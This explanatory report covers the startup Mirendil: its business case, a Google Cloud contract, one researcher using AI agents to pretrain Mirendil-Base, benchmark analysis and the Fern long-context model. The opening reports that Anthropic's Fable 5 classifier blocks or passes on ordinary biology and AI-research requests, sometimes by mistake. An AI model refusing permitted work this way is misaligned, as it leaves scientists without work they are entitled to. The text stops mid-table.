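Neyshabur's own complaint was about medicine. In the posts that Goldman quoted, he imagined Fable 5 telling somebody who studies Alzheimer's with the help of AI that it was "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI side of the work. By Anthropic's description, the AI part of such a project would normally be unaffected, since a model that predicts disease risk is not a frontier language model. The biology part would be affected, because at launch Fable 5 passed most requests on biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Scientists did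 lose access to the best model, but mainly because Anthropic feared biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in a later update, *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research".

The line between frontier development and other AI research may also be hard to draw. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described it as extremely blurry, if it exists at all. If a biologist pretrained a language model on protein sequences, for example, the code for loading the data, spreading the work over many chips and recovering from crashes would look much like the code for a chatbot, and a classifier could easily mistake one for the other. Anthropic admitted that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner. It has not published how often the classifier stops scientists by mistake, the figure that would matter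 most for Mirendil's case.

### Could the laboratories sell the same tools?

The obvious objection to the investors' argument is that a large laboratory already has the models, computing power and customers to offer automated AI research to outsiders at any time. Mirendil had about 20 people and did not yet have anything to sell in June.

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 makes the objection more concrete. Working for more than a week with only high-level human guidance, Mythos 5 assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. It then designed and trained a model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic reported that this model beat one recently published in *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. This is very nearly what Mirendil wants to offer a biology department, and a general-purpose model did it before Mirendil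 had launched. It was one project by Anthropic staff who knew the model well, so it doesn't show that an ordinary department could repeat it. But Anthropic was planning to give selected biologists a version of the model without the biology restrictions.

Bornstein and Aubakirova replied that a laboratory that sold its full research platform would help rivals catch up, and that a tool made for its own researchers might not suit anyone else. They added that research teams need a cultural shift to make replacing themselves their mission.

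The investors' argument about incentives is strongest in the market for general AI development, where customers compete with the laboratories. Anthropic has good reason not to help another company build a better model than Claude. The argument is much weaker in the scientific market, which Mirendil was founded to serve. A pharmaceutical company that trains a model to predict side effects takes no business from Anthropic and would pay it for heavy use of Claude during the work.

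Mirendil might still win scientific customers for other reasons. Some organisations will want a supplier that isn't also an AI giant, or a system they can run on their own computers. Others may worry about losing access. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether for a time in June, after the Trump administration imposed export controls, according to The Next Web. A research group using either model for a long experiment would have had to stop or switch models. Independence from Anthropic would have helped then, but the government could also restrict Mirendil's models if they became powerful enough.

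Mirendil may also have less time than the investors' argument suggests. If scientists will pay for automated AI research, the laboratories will notice, and they can adapt an internal tool faster than a new company can catch up with their models. Other startups have the same idea, and one of them, Recursive, was already describing its own automated AI research system in July.

### The Google Cloud contract

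On 6 August Google announced that Mirendil would rent AI chips through Google Cloud. Mowry described a mix of Google's own chips, called TPUs, and Nvidia systems. The contract covers pretraining, post-training (including large-scale reinforcement learning), storage and networking. Google also worked with Mirendil on a system for setting up and managing groups of both kinds of chip in one place, so that Mirendil's researchers don't have to do this by hand.

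A group of TPU v5p chips, a generation that Google introduced in 2023, was already running in August, and the Nvidia systems were to follow. Mowry wrote that accepting both kinds had allowed Mirendil to get computing power very quickly. But programmers often have to adapt training code to each kind of chip to make it run fast, and Mirendil wants its agents to take over this sort of tedious work.

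Mirendil's cloud contract with Google seems at odds with its investors' claim that large laboratories won't equip their rivals. Google develops Gemini, and Mowry noted that nearly every major AI lab uses Google's cloud. Renting out chips is different from selling an automated researcher, because a competitor can usually rent chips elsewhere. But Google's example shows that a large AI developer will sell a scarce and valuable input to competitors if the business is good enough.

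TechCrunch reported that the contract was worth more than $100 million over several years, which is more than half of the $200 million Mirendil had raised by then. The seed round could probably have covered it. If the contract came to $100 million over three years, and each of 20 employees cost $1 million a year, the company would have spent $160 million by the end. That would have left little for a larger team or a much bigger model. But $100 million is more than ten times what Mirendil says it spent on computing for the whole Mirendil-Base project, so the contract gave its researchers a lot of room for experiments.

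Other neolabs signed larger cloud contracts. Nine days before Google's announcement, Recursive agreed to a multi-year, $410 million contract with Amazon's cloud business, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab had expanded its arrangement with Google in April. That contract was worth "single-digit billions", according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026). At that value, it would be at least ten times as large as the minimum reported for Mirendil's.

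These totals are commitments over years, and customers don't always spend them on schedule. The travel technology company Sabre signed a ten-year agreement with Google Cloud worth about $2 billion in January 2020. The Information reported that Sabre had spent less than $10 million after about 18 months, roughly $80 million less than Google had expected by then. Sabre was slowly moving old systems off mainframes, and its own bureaucracy delayed the work. A startup with a model to train will probably use its chips much faster.

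## How one researcher and AI agents trained Mirendil-Base (to October 2026)

On 21 October 2026 Mirendil reported in a post, *Pretraining at Scale Without a Pretraining Team*, that one researcher directing AI agents had pretrained the coding model Mirendil-Base in three and a half months with less than $10 million of computing. According to 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), the fullest press account of the project, a model with up to 500 billion parameters normally takes at least a few dozen people, and several hundred at the large companies. Some design the model, others clean and mix trillions of tokens of text, and others keep thousands of chips running. Mirendil wanted to see whether agents could take over enough of this work for one person to do the rest.

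### Starting from an empty repository

The project began with an empty code repository. The researcher and the agents were not allowed to use a ready-made pretraining framework or code from earlier projects, but they could use general libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. A programmer writes a model's calculations with these libraries, which then compute the gradients and run everything on AI chips.

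That leaves a lot to build, mainly because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. With the usual training method, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes of memory, for the parameter itself, its gradient and some running averages. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, or 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and one with 500 billion needs 100 chips. In practice both need more, to hold intermediate results. The training software has to split the model over the chips, pass results between them at every step, and save its progress regularly so that one broken chip doesn't ruin a week's work. Frameworks such as Nvidia's Megatron already do this, but Mirendil's agents wrote their own software for it, as well as the code for the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the data processing.

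The division of labour stayed broadly the same throughout. Agents wrote the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures, while the researcher chose which ideas to try, decided which results to trust and stepped in when necessary. In this first stage, for example, an agent might write and test two ways of splitting the model, and the researcher would pick one.

Although the agents wrote the code from scratch, they could look at popular open-source projects as examples, 字母榜 noted. The language models behind them had almost certainly learned from much of the same code. The rule against reusing code still made the test harder, because a team that adapts an existing framework also gets years of other people's bug fixes. A company that only wanted a model would probably not impose that rule.

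### Data, experiments and the final run

All the training data was public: code from GitHub, web pages and published datasets. Mirendil bought no data, generated none for training and did not train on another model's answers. These last two restrictions matter because a developer can easily make a model look good by training it on a stronger model's text, which would show little about the developer's own ability to pretrain. Some AI-written text must have got in anyway, since GitHub and the web contained a great deal of it by 2026.

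Developers then have to decide how much of each kind of data to use. A coding model needs code, but explanations on web pages may help it learn what the code is for. Developers usually choose the proportions by training small models on different mixtures. The agents could set up and run these experiments, and a hundred runs the size of Vergnes's $998 model would have cost only about 1% of Mirendil's budget.

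It is harder to know whether the result of a small experiment will hold for a large model. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, another startup that builds coding models, approached this. Magic trained models with roughly 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations and measured how well each predicted code it had not seen. The scores were 0.246, 0.222 and 0.202 bits per byte, where lower is better. A developer can fit a curve to results like these to estimate what a larger run will achieve. A new data mixture is worth adopting if it lowers the whole curve, but a change that helps only the smallest model may be useless or even harmful in the final run. At Mirendil, the researcher had to decide whether to trust results of this kind.

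The agents also worked on kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. For example, one kernel might multiply two tables of numbers and write the result to memory, and a second might read it back to add something. A combined kernel can skip writing and rereading that result, and so finish sooner. Agents are well suited to this work because a test program can check that the new kernel gives the same numbers and measure how long it takes. Google was already using its coding agent AlphaEvolve in a similar way on its own training process.

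Mirendil credited its architecture, data mixture, other data improvements and kernels with a significant gain in efficiency. 字母榜 gives no figure for any of them, so it's unclear whether most of the gain came from one good idea or many small changes. This would be useful to know because finding a new architecture is much closer to research than speeding up a kernel.

The final run used the recipe from these experiments. At that stage most of the work is monitoring. If the model's error suddenly jumps, an agent can search the logs and find a cause, such as a damaged batch of data. Someone must then decide whether to continue or go back to the last saved copy and lose a day, and Mirendil left such decisions to the researcher. The finished model came second in the company's test of code prediction.

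EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026) reports that the test used code published after training. Training must therefore have ended some time before 21 October, and the project must have begun by early July, around when the company launched.

### What "99% of the code" means

Agents wrote more than 99% of the project's code. 杨 applied the figure to experiments and troubleshooting as well, but EconoTimes and MoveTheNeedle.news both gave it as a share of code, which is more likely what Mirendil measured. The figure is less impressive than it may seem, because Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May, including changes to large existing systems. And a researcher who writes only the few lines that set the data mixture may still have made one of the project's most important decisions.

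A count of the researcher's interventions would make it clearer how independently the agents worked. Resolution, a research organisation that works on AI alignment, gave such a count for a different project in September. Its agents translated a famous 1964 proof by the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka, along with later versions, into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They produced about 600,000 lines in a week, and EconoTimes reported that a researcher intervened at about 30 points, or four or five times a day. If Mirendil's researcher stepped in about that often, the agents were working quite independently, but if it was every ten minutes, they were closer to very fast assistants.

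It is also unclear which language models powered the agents, since none of the press accounts names them. They were probably other developers' models, because Mirendil had not yet released one and expected its own models to help build the next generation. This matters because Mirendil would almost certainly have needed Anthropic's approval to use Claude for such a project. With an open model, neither Mirendil nor anyone repeating the project would need permission.

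### What the $10 million covers

Mirendil's cost figure is more complete than most, since AI companies often give only the price of the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. But Mirendil's figure covers only computing and excludes several other costs.

| Included | Not included |
|---|---|
| The agents' own use of language models | The researcher's salary and colleagues' time |
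| Data processing | Development of Mirendil's agent platform, Lor |
| Preliminary experiments | Post-training |
| The final pretraining run | The larger versions of the model |

The entry for Lor is partly a guess. MoveTheNeedle.news reported that Mirendil uses Lor internally, so the agents probably ran on it, but building the platform was a separate project. A team without such a platform would have to build or rent one first.

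Resolution's project gives a rough idea of what Mirendil's agents may have cost. Resolution's agents read about 100 billion tokens and wrote 300 million in a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. At that rate, 15 weeks would cost about $2 million, or a fifth of Mirendil's budget. Mirendil's agents may have worked much more or much less than Resolution's, but Mirendil probably still spent a significant amount on them, in effect replacing some of its spending on salaries.

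### How much training $10 million buys

Mirendil has not said how many chips it used or how many tokens the model went through, but the budget sets a rough limit. Suppose that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100. Then:

$10 million ÷ $2 = 5 million chip-hours

5 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

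That is about 2,000 chips running day and night for three and a half months.

Other projects suggest that this is a reasonable middle estimate. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the costs of its V3 model in December 2024, also assuming $2 per chip-hour, and its chips averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Vergnes paid more per hour, about $2.90, but his newer chips were about three times as fast as assumed here. Magic put the cost of half of GPT-3's training compute at about $0.5 million. (GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations.)

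| Based on | Operations per dollar | Operations for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ per second | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Vergnes | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Magic | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

Vergnes's rate is probably too optimistic for Mirendil. His model was small enough to train on eight chips, which spend far less time waiting for one another than thousands do. The Google TPU v5p chips that Mirendil was running in August can't perform many more than 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, even in theory. If the researcher used those, the budget bought less than the amount in the first row, unless Google charged much less than $2 an hour.

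The size of the model this could train depends on how many parameters each token passes through. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters are divided into many blocks, and a small program sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token counts only these active parameters.

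The table applies this rule to the full $10 million and to a perhaps more realistic $4 million for the final run, which leaves $6 million for agents, data and experiments.

| Active parameters | Tokens for $10 million | Tokens for $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 60 trillion | 24 trillion |
| 40 billion | 30 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 100 billion | 12 trillion | 4.8 trillion |
| 500 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1 trillion |

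DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Mirendil could afford about as many, even with only $4 million for the final run, if its model had around 30 billion active parameters, which would be normal for a mixture-of-experts model of this size. Mirendil-Base is probably a mixture-of-experts model, since all five models that Mirendil chose for comparison are, according to 字母榜.

The last row is much less plausible. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that an ordinary model, which uses all its parameters for every token, makes the best use of computing when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 500 billion parameters, that means 10 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost over $40 million at the assumed price. At the bottom of Mirendil's range, an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters would need only 2 trillion tokens and cost less than $2 million. The budget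 is therefore believable for most of the range, but at the top only a mixture of experts would make sense.

### Did Mirendil save on computing or on people?

The compute for Mirendil-Base was not especially cheap compared with DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, including a small amount for post-training but not the earlier research and experiments. Mirendil's figure of "less than $10 million" includes experiments, so the two projects may have spent similar amounts on their final runs. DeepSeek also trained V3 almost two years earlier, and V3 is a general model rather than one for code.

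The difference in staff is far larger. DeepSeek's V3 report lists around 200 contributors, though some labelled data or worked on the business side. If an AI researcher costs $1 million a year, three and a half months of work costs about $300,000 for one researcher, nearly $9 million for a team of 30, and $29 million for a team of 100. The cost of the 30-person team is almost as much as Mirendil's whole computing limit. Even if agents added $2 million to the computing bill, the saving on staff would be large.

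According to Magic's figures from September 2026, its model matched DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro base model with about a fiftieth of the computing operations, at a cost of around $0.5 million. At the same price per operation, V4 Pro would have cost about $25 million. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute for about $4 million, and estimated that reaching the same level with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

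Mirendil-Base also beat V4 Pro's base model in Mirendil's test of code prediction. Mirendil and Magic used different code for their tests, so their scores can't show which startup's model is better. But Magic appears to have matched V4 Pro for $0.5 million, a twentieth of the most that Mirendil could have spent. That figure covers one training run. Magic gave no cost for the earlier improvements to its recipe, which it said had been "compounding for … a while". Mirendil may well have trained efficiently too, but its more unusual achievement was training a model with one researcher and AI agents instead of a team.

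Mirendil argued that pretraining used to be limited by the need for a team of experts, which took years to assemble, and is now limited by computing power, data and the judgement of whoever directs the agents. If that's right, hiring would matter less and fundraising more, because a laboratory with 20 researchers could run several projects like Mirendil-Base at once, provided it could pay for the chips.

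### Could somebody else repeat it?

字母榜 doubted that Mirendil had lowered the barrier much. Ten million dollars is little to a large AI company but out of reach for most individuals and small teams. An ordinary engineer also could not simply take the researcher's place, since Mirendil's staff are among the most experienced in Silicon Valley.

The argument about money is the weaker of the two. A hospital that wants to predict a disease could start with a model closer in size to Vergnes's, for thousands of dollars, and doesn't need a coding model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

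Press accounts don't identify the researcher who trained Mirendil-Base, so outsiders can't tell how much pretraining experience that person had. The researcher did have colleagues from several of the large AI laboratories, including founders who had worked on Gemini and Grok. Even if none of them wrote code for the project, advice from someone who has seen the same failure before can save a week of work. Google had also helped Mirendil build a system for managing its chips, which would have reduced the researcher's work if Mirendil-Base was trained with it.

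Judgement may also be difficult to separate from the work agents now do, because people learn which results to trust partly by running experiments themselves and being wrong. Vergnes trained his model to learn "the parts you can only learn by starting from scratch". He worked alone, though he drew heavily on nanochat, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He found that the first time training went wrong was enough to justify the effort of careful engineering. A biologist who leaves everything to agents would get a model sooner but might not notice when the agents had wrongly trusted a result, for example after testing the model on its training data.

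The objection hardly matters for an AI laboratory. If one expert with agents can do what used to take dozens of experts, that is a big change even if nobody else can do it. The objection matters much more for Mirendil's plan to serve scientists, because they lack this experience. Mirendil could test the plan fairly cheaply by giving ten outside scientists the same agents and $10,000 each to train a small model in their own field, then counting how often they had to ask its staff for help.

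## What the code-prediction test shows about Mirendil-Base

Mirendil's main evidence that Mirendil-Base was a good model was a test of how well it predicts code it has not seen. Lower scores are better, and Mirendil-Base scored 0.222, behind Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 0.193. 字母榜 described the scores only as cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model gave to the text that came next. EconoTimes confirmed that the scores are in bits per byte.

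### How bits per byte works

At each point in a file, the test program looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually follows and counts −log₂ p bits for it. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits, and certainty costs nothing. The program then adds up the bits and divides by the size of the file:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / number of bytes

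For example, the line "return x" has eight characters, or eight bytes. If a model gives "return" a probability of 50% and " x" a probability of 25%, the total is 1 + 2 = 3 bits, or 0.375 bits per byte.

Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens. Another model might split the same word into "ret" and "urn". If it gives "ret" a probability of 50%, "urn" almost 100% and " x" 25%, it has predicted the line as well as the first model, and its score is also 0.375. Averaged per token, its score would be 1 bit and the first model's 1.5, only because they split the text differently.

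The score can also be read as a file size, because a technique called arithmetic coding can use a model's probabilities to store text in almost exactly that number of bits. At Kimi K3's 0.193 bits per byte, a one-megabyte codebase shrinks to about 24.1 kilobytes. At 0.222, it shrinks to about 27.8 kilobytes, so Kimi K3 would need 13% less space. This isn't a practical way to store code, since unpacking the file requires running the same enormous model.

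In terms of guessing, if a token of code is four bytes long on average, Kimi K3 typically gave the right token a probability of about 59% and Mirendil-Base about 54%. (These are geometric means, the kind of average that fits the formula.)

### The ranking

Mirendil compared its model with five others. The published scores are averages over seven code repositories from outside the company. Mirendil also tested the models on its internal code. The last column of the table converts each external score into a file size.

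| Model | Developer | Stage | Bits per byte | Size of one megabyte of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Post-trained | 0.193 | 24.1 kB |
| Mirendil-Base | Mirendil | Base | 0.222 | 27.8 kB |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Post-trained | 0.242 | 30.3 kB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | DeepSeek | Base | 0.243 | 30.4 kB |
| Nemotron-550B-Base | Nvidia | Base | 0.247 | 30.9 kB |

The fifth comparison model was Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab. Press accounts don't give its score, but it must have been worse than 0.222, since Mirendil-Base came second.

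Losing to Kimi K3 is not a poor result for a model of Mirendil-Base's size. Kimi puts K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, about 6 to 28 times as many. Mirendil-Base's lead over the other models is also larger than it looks. It needed 9% fewer bits than DeepSeek's base model. When Magic gave its own model ten times as much training compute, the score on private code improved by 9%, and another tenfold increase improved it by a further 4%.

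Part of that lead probably comes from specialisation. Mirendil-Base is a coding model, while DeepSeek's model also had to learn medicine, history and many other subjects. Rankings can change a lot with the kind of text. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost tied on Magic's private code, at 0.203 and 0.202, but Nvidia's model was well ahead on written solutions to math problems, at 0.619 against 0.678. Mirendil's test is therefore weak evidence of how its model would do on other kinds of text, such as biology papers.

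Mirendil's repositories were about 20% harder to predict than Magic's code, judging by the scores of DeepSeek's base model on each. But both companies found DeepSeek's model slightly ahead of Nvidia's, which is a small sign that Mirendil ran its competitors' models properly.

The table doesn't include the leading American models. The test needs the probability of every token in a given text, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the base models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. Mirendil-Base came second among six models that Mirendil chose, five of them from other companies.

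### Could the test code have favoured Mirendil-Base?

The AI researcher Chenglei Si objected to the test on Mirendil's internal code. AI agents had recently written much of that code, and agents have habits, such as long explanatory comments or preferred variable names. A model trained on similar code would predict these habits well without necessarily being better at programming. Mirendil's use of external repositories largely answers this objection, because its own agents didn't write them.

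But the external code was new too, and by 2026 agents were writing a lot of the new code on GitHub. A model with more recent training data has trained on more agent-written code and on the latest versions of software libraries. If a popular library renamed a function in the spring of 2026, a model trained on older code will give the new name a lower probability, which adds bits to its score each time the name appears. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, when work on Mirendil-Base was only beginning, so Mirendil could use newer data than any model released by then. Newer data helps programmers who use the model, but it isn't evidence of a better training method.

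Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, is less of a worry because the repositories appeared only after training. The model can't have seen the repositories themselves, but new projects do contain old text, such as licences, copied library code and standard configuration files. If a fifth of the test code were old text that added almost nothing to the score, a score of 0.222 would mean about 0.278 on the other four fifths. However, the other models can also predict this text easily, so it would improve all the scores and probably not change the order much.

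The small number of repositories is a more serious weakness. If Mirendil-Base had scored 0.24 on six of the seven, about level with GLM-5.3, and 0.114 on one full of repetitive code, its average would still be 0.222. Press accounts give only the averages and don't name the repositories, so outsiders can't tell whether the lead was consistent.

If Mirendil named the seven repositories and gave a score for each, anyone with enough chips could check the figures for Kimi K3 and for the DeepSeek and Nvidia base models, which are free to download. Checking Mirendil-Base would require access to the model. Mirendil called it "a competitive coding model" in its November funding announcement but did not cite an outside evaluation there.

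### Comparing a base model with post-trained ones

Mirendil pointed out that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 had already been through post-training. Post-training shifts a model's probabilities towards useful answers, which usually makes it worse at continuing text, the ability this test measures. Halfway through a source file, a post-trained model may assign a high probability to an explanation or a corrected version of the function, when the real file leaves any mistakes in place and continues with the next function.

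字母榜 concluded that Kimi K3's lead over Mirendil-Base is larger than the gap in their scores. This is very likely right, since K3 won despite a handicap. The same reasoning makes Mirendil-Base's win over GLM-5.3 less convincing, because the base model behind GLM-5.3 might have scored better than 0.242, perhaps better than Mirendil-Base.

The fairest comparisons are therefore with the DeepSeek and Nvidia base models, which Mirendil-Base beat by 9% and 10%. Those are good results for one researcher with a small budget, even after accounting for the model's specialisation in code and its newer data.

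### Does better prediction lead to better software?

Many of the bits in this kind of test come from choices that don't affect whether a program works, and a programmer doesn't need a model to guess those. If the author called a variable "total" and the model gave that name a probability of 5%, the penalty is 4.3 bits, though "sum" would have worked just as well. If the model gives only 50% to the correct "<" in a comparison where "<=" would crash the program, the penalty is just 1 bit. Models that predict code better still tend to program better, because both skills depend on following what the code does. But the link is loose enough that a 9% lead could disappear on real tasks.

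In *SWE-PreTrain*, Chai (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 1.76 million recorded sessions of coding agents, totaling about 65 billion tokens. The models had no general pretraining and did not learn from a stronger model. While developing the recipe, he chose designs by their prediction scores, measured in bits per byte, on 495 sessions from repositories that were not in the training data. He counted only the bytes in the agents' tool calls, which contain the commands they ran and the edits they made.

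Chai tested the models on real programming tasks only after that. He took 91 of the easier problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 from open-source projects, and gave each model one attempt at each. Automated tests checked the solutions. In one problem, a function in the data library xarray returned a reference to a dataset's attributes instead of a copy, so changing the merged data also changed the original. Chai's smallest model, with 22.8 million parameters outside its token tables, fixed this in 25 tool calls.

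| Parameters outside the token tables | Tasks solved with a standard recipe | Tasks solved with Chai's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 0 of 91 | 3 of 91 |
| 340 million | 15 of 91 | 23 of 91 |
| 905 million | 25 of 91 | 34 of 91 |

With one attempt per task, luck could account for part of any single difference, but Chai's recipe did better at all four sizes he tried. So a developer can use a prediction score to work towards models that solve more tasks, at least when the score is measured on the right text.

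The ranking of models depended heavily on which text was scored. In earlier work, Chai had measured how well models predicted everything in an agent's session, including the computer's printed output. Models that did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, tended to have worse prediction scores. The printed output caused this reversal. When he counted only the commands that agents wrote after reading the output, models that did better on the benchmark tended to have better prediction scores.

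Mirendil's test falls between the two. A coding agent has to write source code, so predicting it is more relevant than predicting a screen full of error messages. But most of an agent's work is searching for bugs, running tests and dropping ideas that fail, and a finished repository doesn't record how the programmer did those things. Chai's models were also at least 100 times smaller than Mirendil-Base, and his tasks were easy. His results make Mirendil's kind of evidence more believable in general, but they can't predict how many tasks Mirendil-Base would solve.

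Mirendil began to answer that question five days later, when it published task scores for Fern, the post-trained version. The prediction test is still useful because it measures pretraining alone, and the one-researcher project had set out to do pretraining.

### The Large and XL versions

Mirendil was already training two bigger models when it presented Mirendil-Base.

| Model | Parameters | Training completed by 21 October |
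|---|---|---|
| Mirendil-Base | 100 to 500 billion | 100% |
| Mirendil-Base-Large | 500 billion to 2 trillion | About 80% |
| Mirendil-Base-XL | 2 to 10 trillion | About 19% |

According to 字母榜, XL had almost caught up with Large's current score when it was less than a fifth of the way through. A rough calculation suggests that this is about what one should expect, though the outlet took it as a sign that one person might soon train a model with trillions of parameters.

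The geometric midpoints of the size ranges are about 220 billion parameters for Mirendil-Base, 1 trillion for Large and 4.5 trillion for XL. If all three models train on the same number of tokens and use the same share of their parameters for each one, each step up in size multiplies the computing by about 4.5. If the final run of Mirendil-Base cost $4 million, the complete runs would cost about $18 million for Large and $80 million for XL. By 21 October, Large would have used 80% of $18 million, or about $14 million, and XL 19% of $80 million, or about $15 million. Two models trained with the same recipe and about the same amount of computing usually get similar scores, even if one is much bigger.

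The results are partial, but 杨 reported that both models were improving as Mirendil expected for their size. This suggests that the recipe the agents developed for Mirendil-Base also works at larger scales, and that neither run had become seriously unstable, as big training runs sometimes do.

The final scores are harder to predict. Developers usually make the training steps smaller towards the end of a run, which often improves prediction noticeably, so Large's score at 80% may understate how good it will be. XL still had more than four fifths of its run left, and a curve that has followed expectations so far can flatten if the good data runs out. Neither curve shows how well the models will carry out tasks after post-training.

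The cost estimate also shows that a small team's advantage shrinks quickly as models grow. A single training run for XL would cost $80 million, or 40% of the seed round, while agents might save only as much in salaries as they did for Mirendil-Base. XL would also be in the same size class as Kimi K3, and a good prediction score would be a much stronger result for a model that large. But Mirendil gave no completion dates for its two larger models in October, and its 12 November funding announcement didn't mention either of them.

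## Fern and the ten-million-token context window (October 2026)

Mirendil presented Fern on 26 October 2026, in the post *Introducing Fern*, as a model that can take in up to 10 million tokens at once. The first version, Fern 0.1, is Mirendil-Base after what 杨 described as one short round of post-training. It accepts only text and code, so researchers have to give it the numbers from a training run instead of the graphs.

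Fern was not yet on general release, but developers could apply for early access. 字母榜 reported that Mirendil's models are aimed at researchers and engineers inside frontier AI labs. These labs already have strong models and are unlikely to let their staff send secret code to a competitor. Smaller companies that train models are probably easier to sell to.

### What the long window is for

Ten million tokens is about 23 megabytes of code, or nearly 500,000 lines, according to 杨. That is enough for a codebase the size of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The window could instead hold the full records of a few dozen to about a hundred agent runs. Mirendil has three main uses in mind.

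The first is debugging. Suppose somebody changes how a training run loads data on Monday, and this makes the run start to get worse on Thursday. An engineer could give Fern the code, the list of changes and four days of logs, and ask what went wrong. With a smaller window, the engineer would have to guess which parts to include, and might leave out Monday's change.

Another use is reading what agents have done, since a person can't read every command that an agent ran over several days. Mirendil wrote that the window is enough for "days of an agent's work", which means the work of one agent or a few. The text that Resolution's agents wrote during their week on Hironaka's proof would alone fill about 30 windows.

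Fern is also meant to check training data for duplicates, leaked test questions, and junk. The window is of limited help here, because a training set of 10 trillion tokens would fill it a million times, and Fern would detect a duplicate only if both copies were in the same batch. Ordinary programs can find exact copies with much less computation. A model is better used to check samples for problems that a simple program can't detect, such as web pages that reword exam questions.

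The company's conversion also implies only 2.3 bytes of code per token. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* equated 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines of code, or 10 tokens per line, while Mirendil's figures imply 20. Either Fern splits code into smaller tokens than Magic's model did, or the two companies had different code in mind. Advertised windows are only roughly comparable, because another model whose tokens averaged four bytes could fit the same 23 megabytes into fewer than 6 million tokens.

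### Why long inputs are expensive

In the attention layers of a transformer, each token produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and then mixes their values according to how well the keys matched:

weight of token j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / sum of the same expression over all earlier tokens

output = sum of (weight of token j × vⱼ)

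Here q is the current query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of the lists. For example, when a model is about to write the arguments of a function, its query may match the keys of the line that defined the function, a million tokens earlier. The model then uses the values from that line to work out which arguments to write. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each of which can pick out different information.

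An input of 10 million tokens has about 5 × 10¹³ pairs of a token and an earlier token. With heads of size 128, each pair takes about 512 arithmetic operations per head. A conventional model with 60 layers and 64 query heads per layer would need

5 × 10¹³ × 512 × 60 × 64 ≈ 10²⁰ operations

to read the input once. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the rate assumed earlier for Mirendil-Base's training, would take about 68 hours, at a cost of nearly $140. All the other calculations would take the same chip only about 25 minutes if the model had 30 billion active parameters. At this length, attention is almost the entire bill.

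Memory is the other problem. The model keeps the keys and values of everything it has read, because otherwise it would have to compute them again for every new token. In a design with 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, the store grows by

2 × 60 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes per token,

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. For 10 million tokens that comes to about 2.5 terabytes, which would fill 31 chips with 80 gigabytes each before the model itself takes up any space. Magic did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, and arrived at 638 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 million tokens, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. The formula above gives about 645 for that model's 126 layers, so the two agree well.

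The chips must also read the entire store each time the model writes a token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so 31 of them could write at most about 40 tokens per second. At $2 per chip-hour, serving one user with a full window would cost $62 an hour. An agent that waits ten minutes for a test to finish must either leave its chips idle or move its store to slower memory.

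### Ways to cut the cost

The example already uses grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory. Its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so the store is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own set. Using one byte per number instead of two would halve the store again, with some loss of precision. DeepSeek-V3 goes further by storing a compressed summary that it uses to compute the keys and values for all its heads.

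Most layers can also do without the full text. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains the design of an open model that finished pretraining in November. Three of every four attention layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens, and the fourth attends to the whole input. Only 12 of the model's 48 layers therefore have to store keys and values for the whole input.

| Design | Memory for 10 million tokens | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
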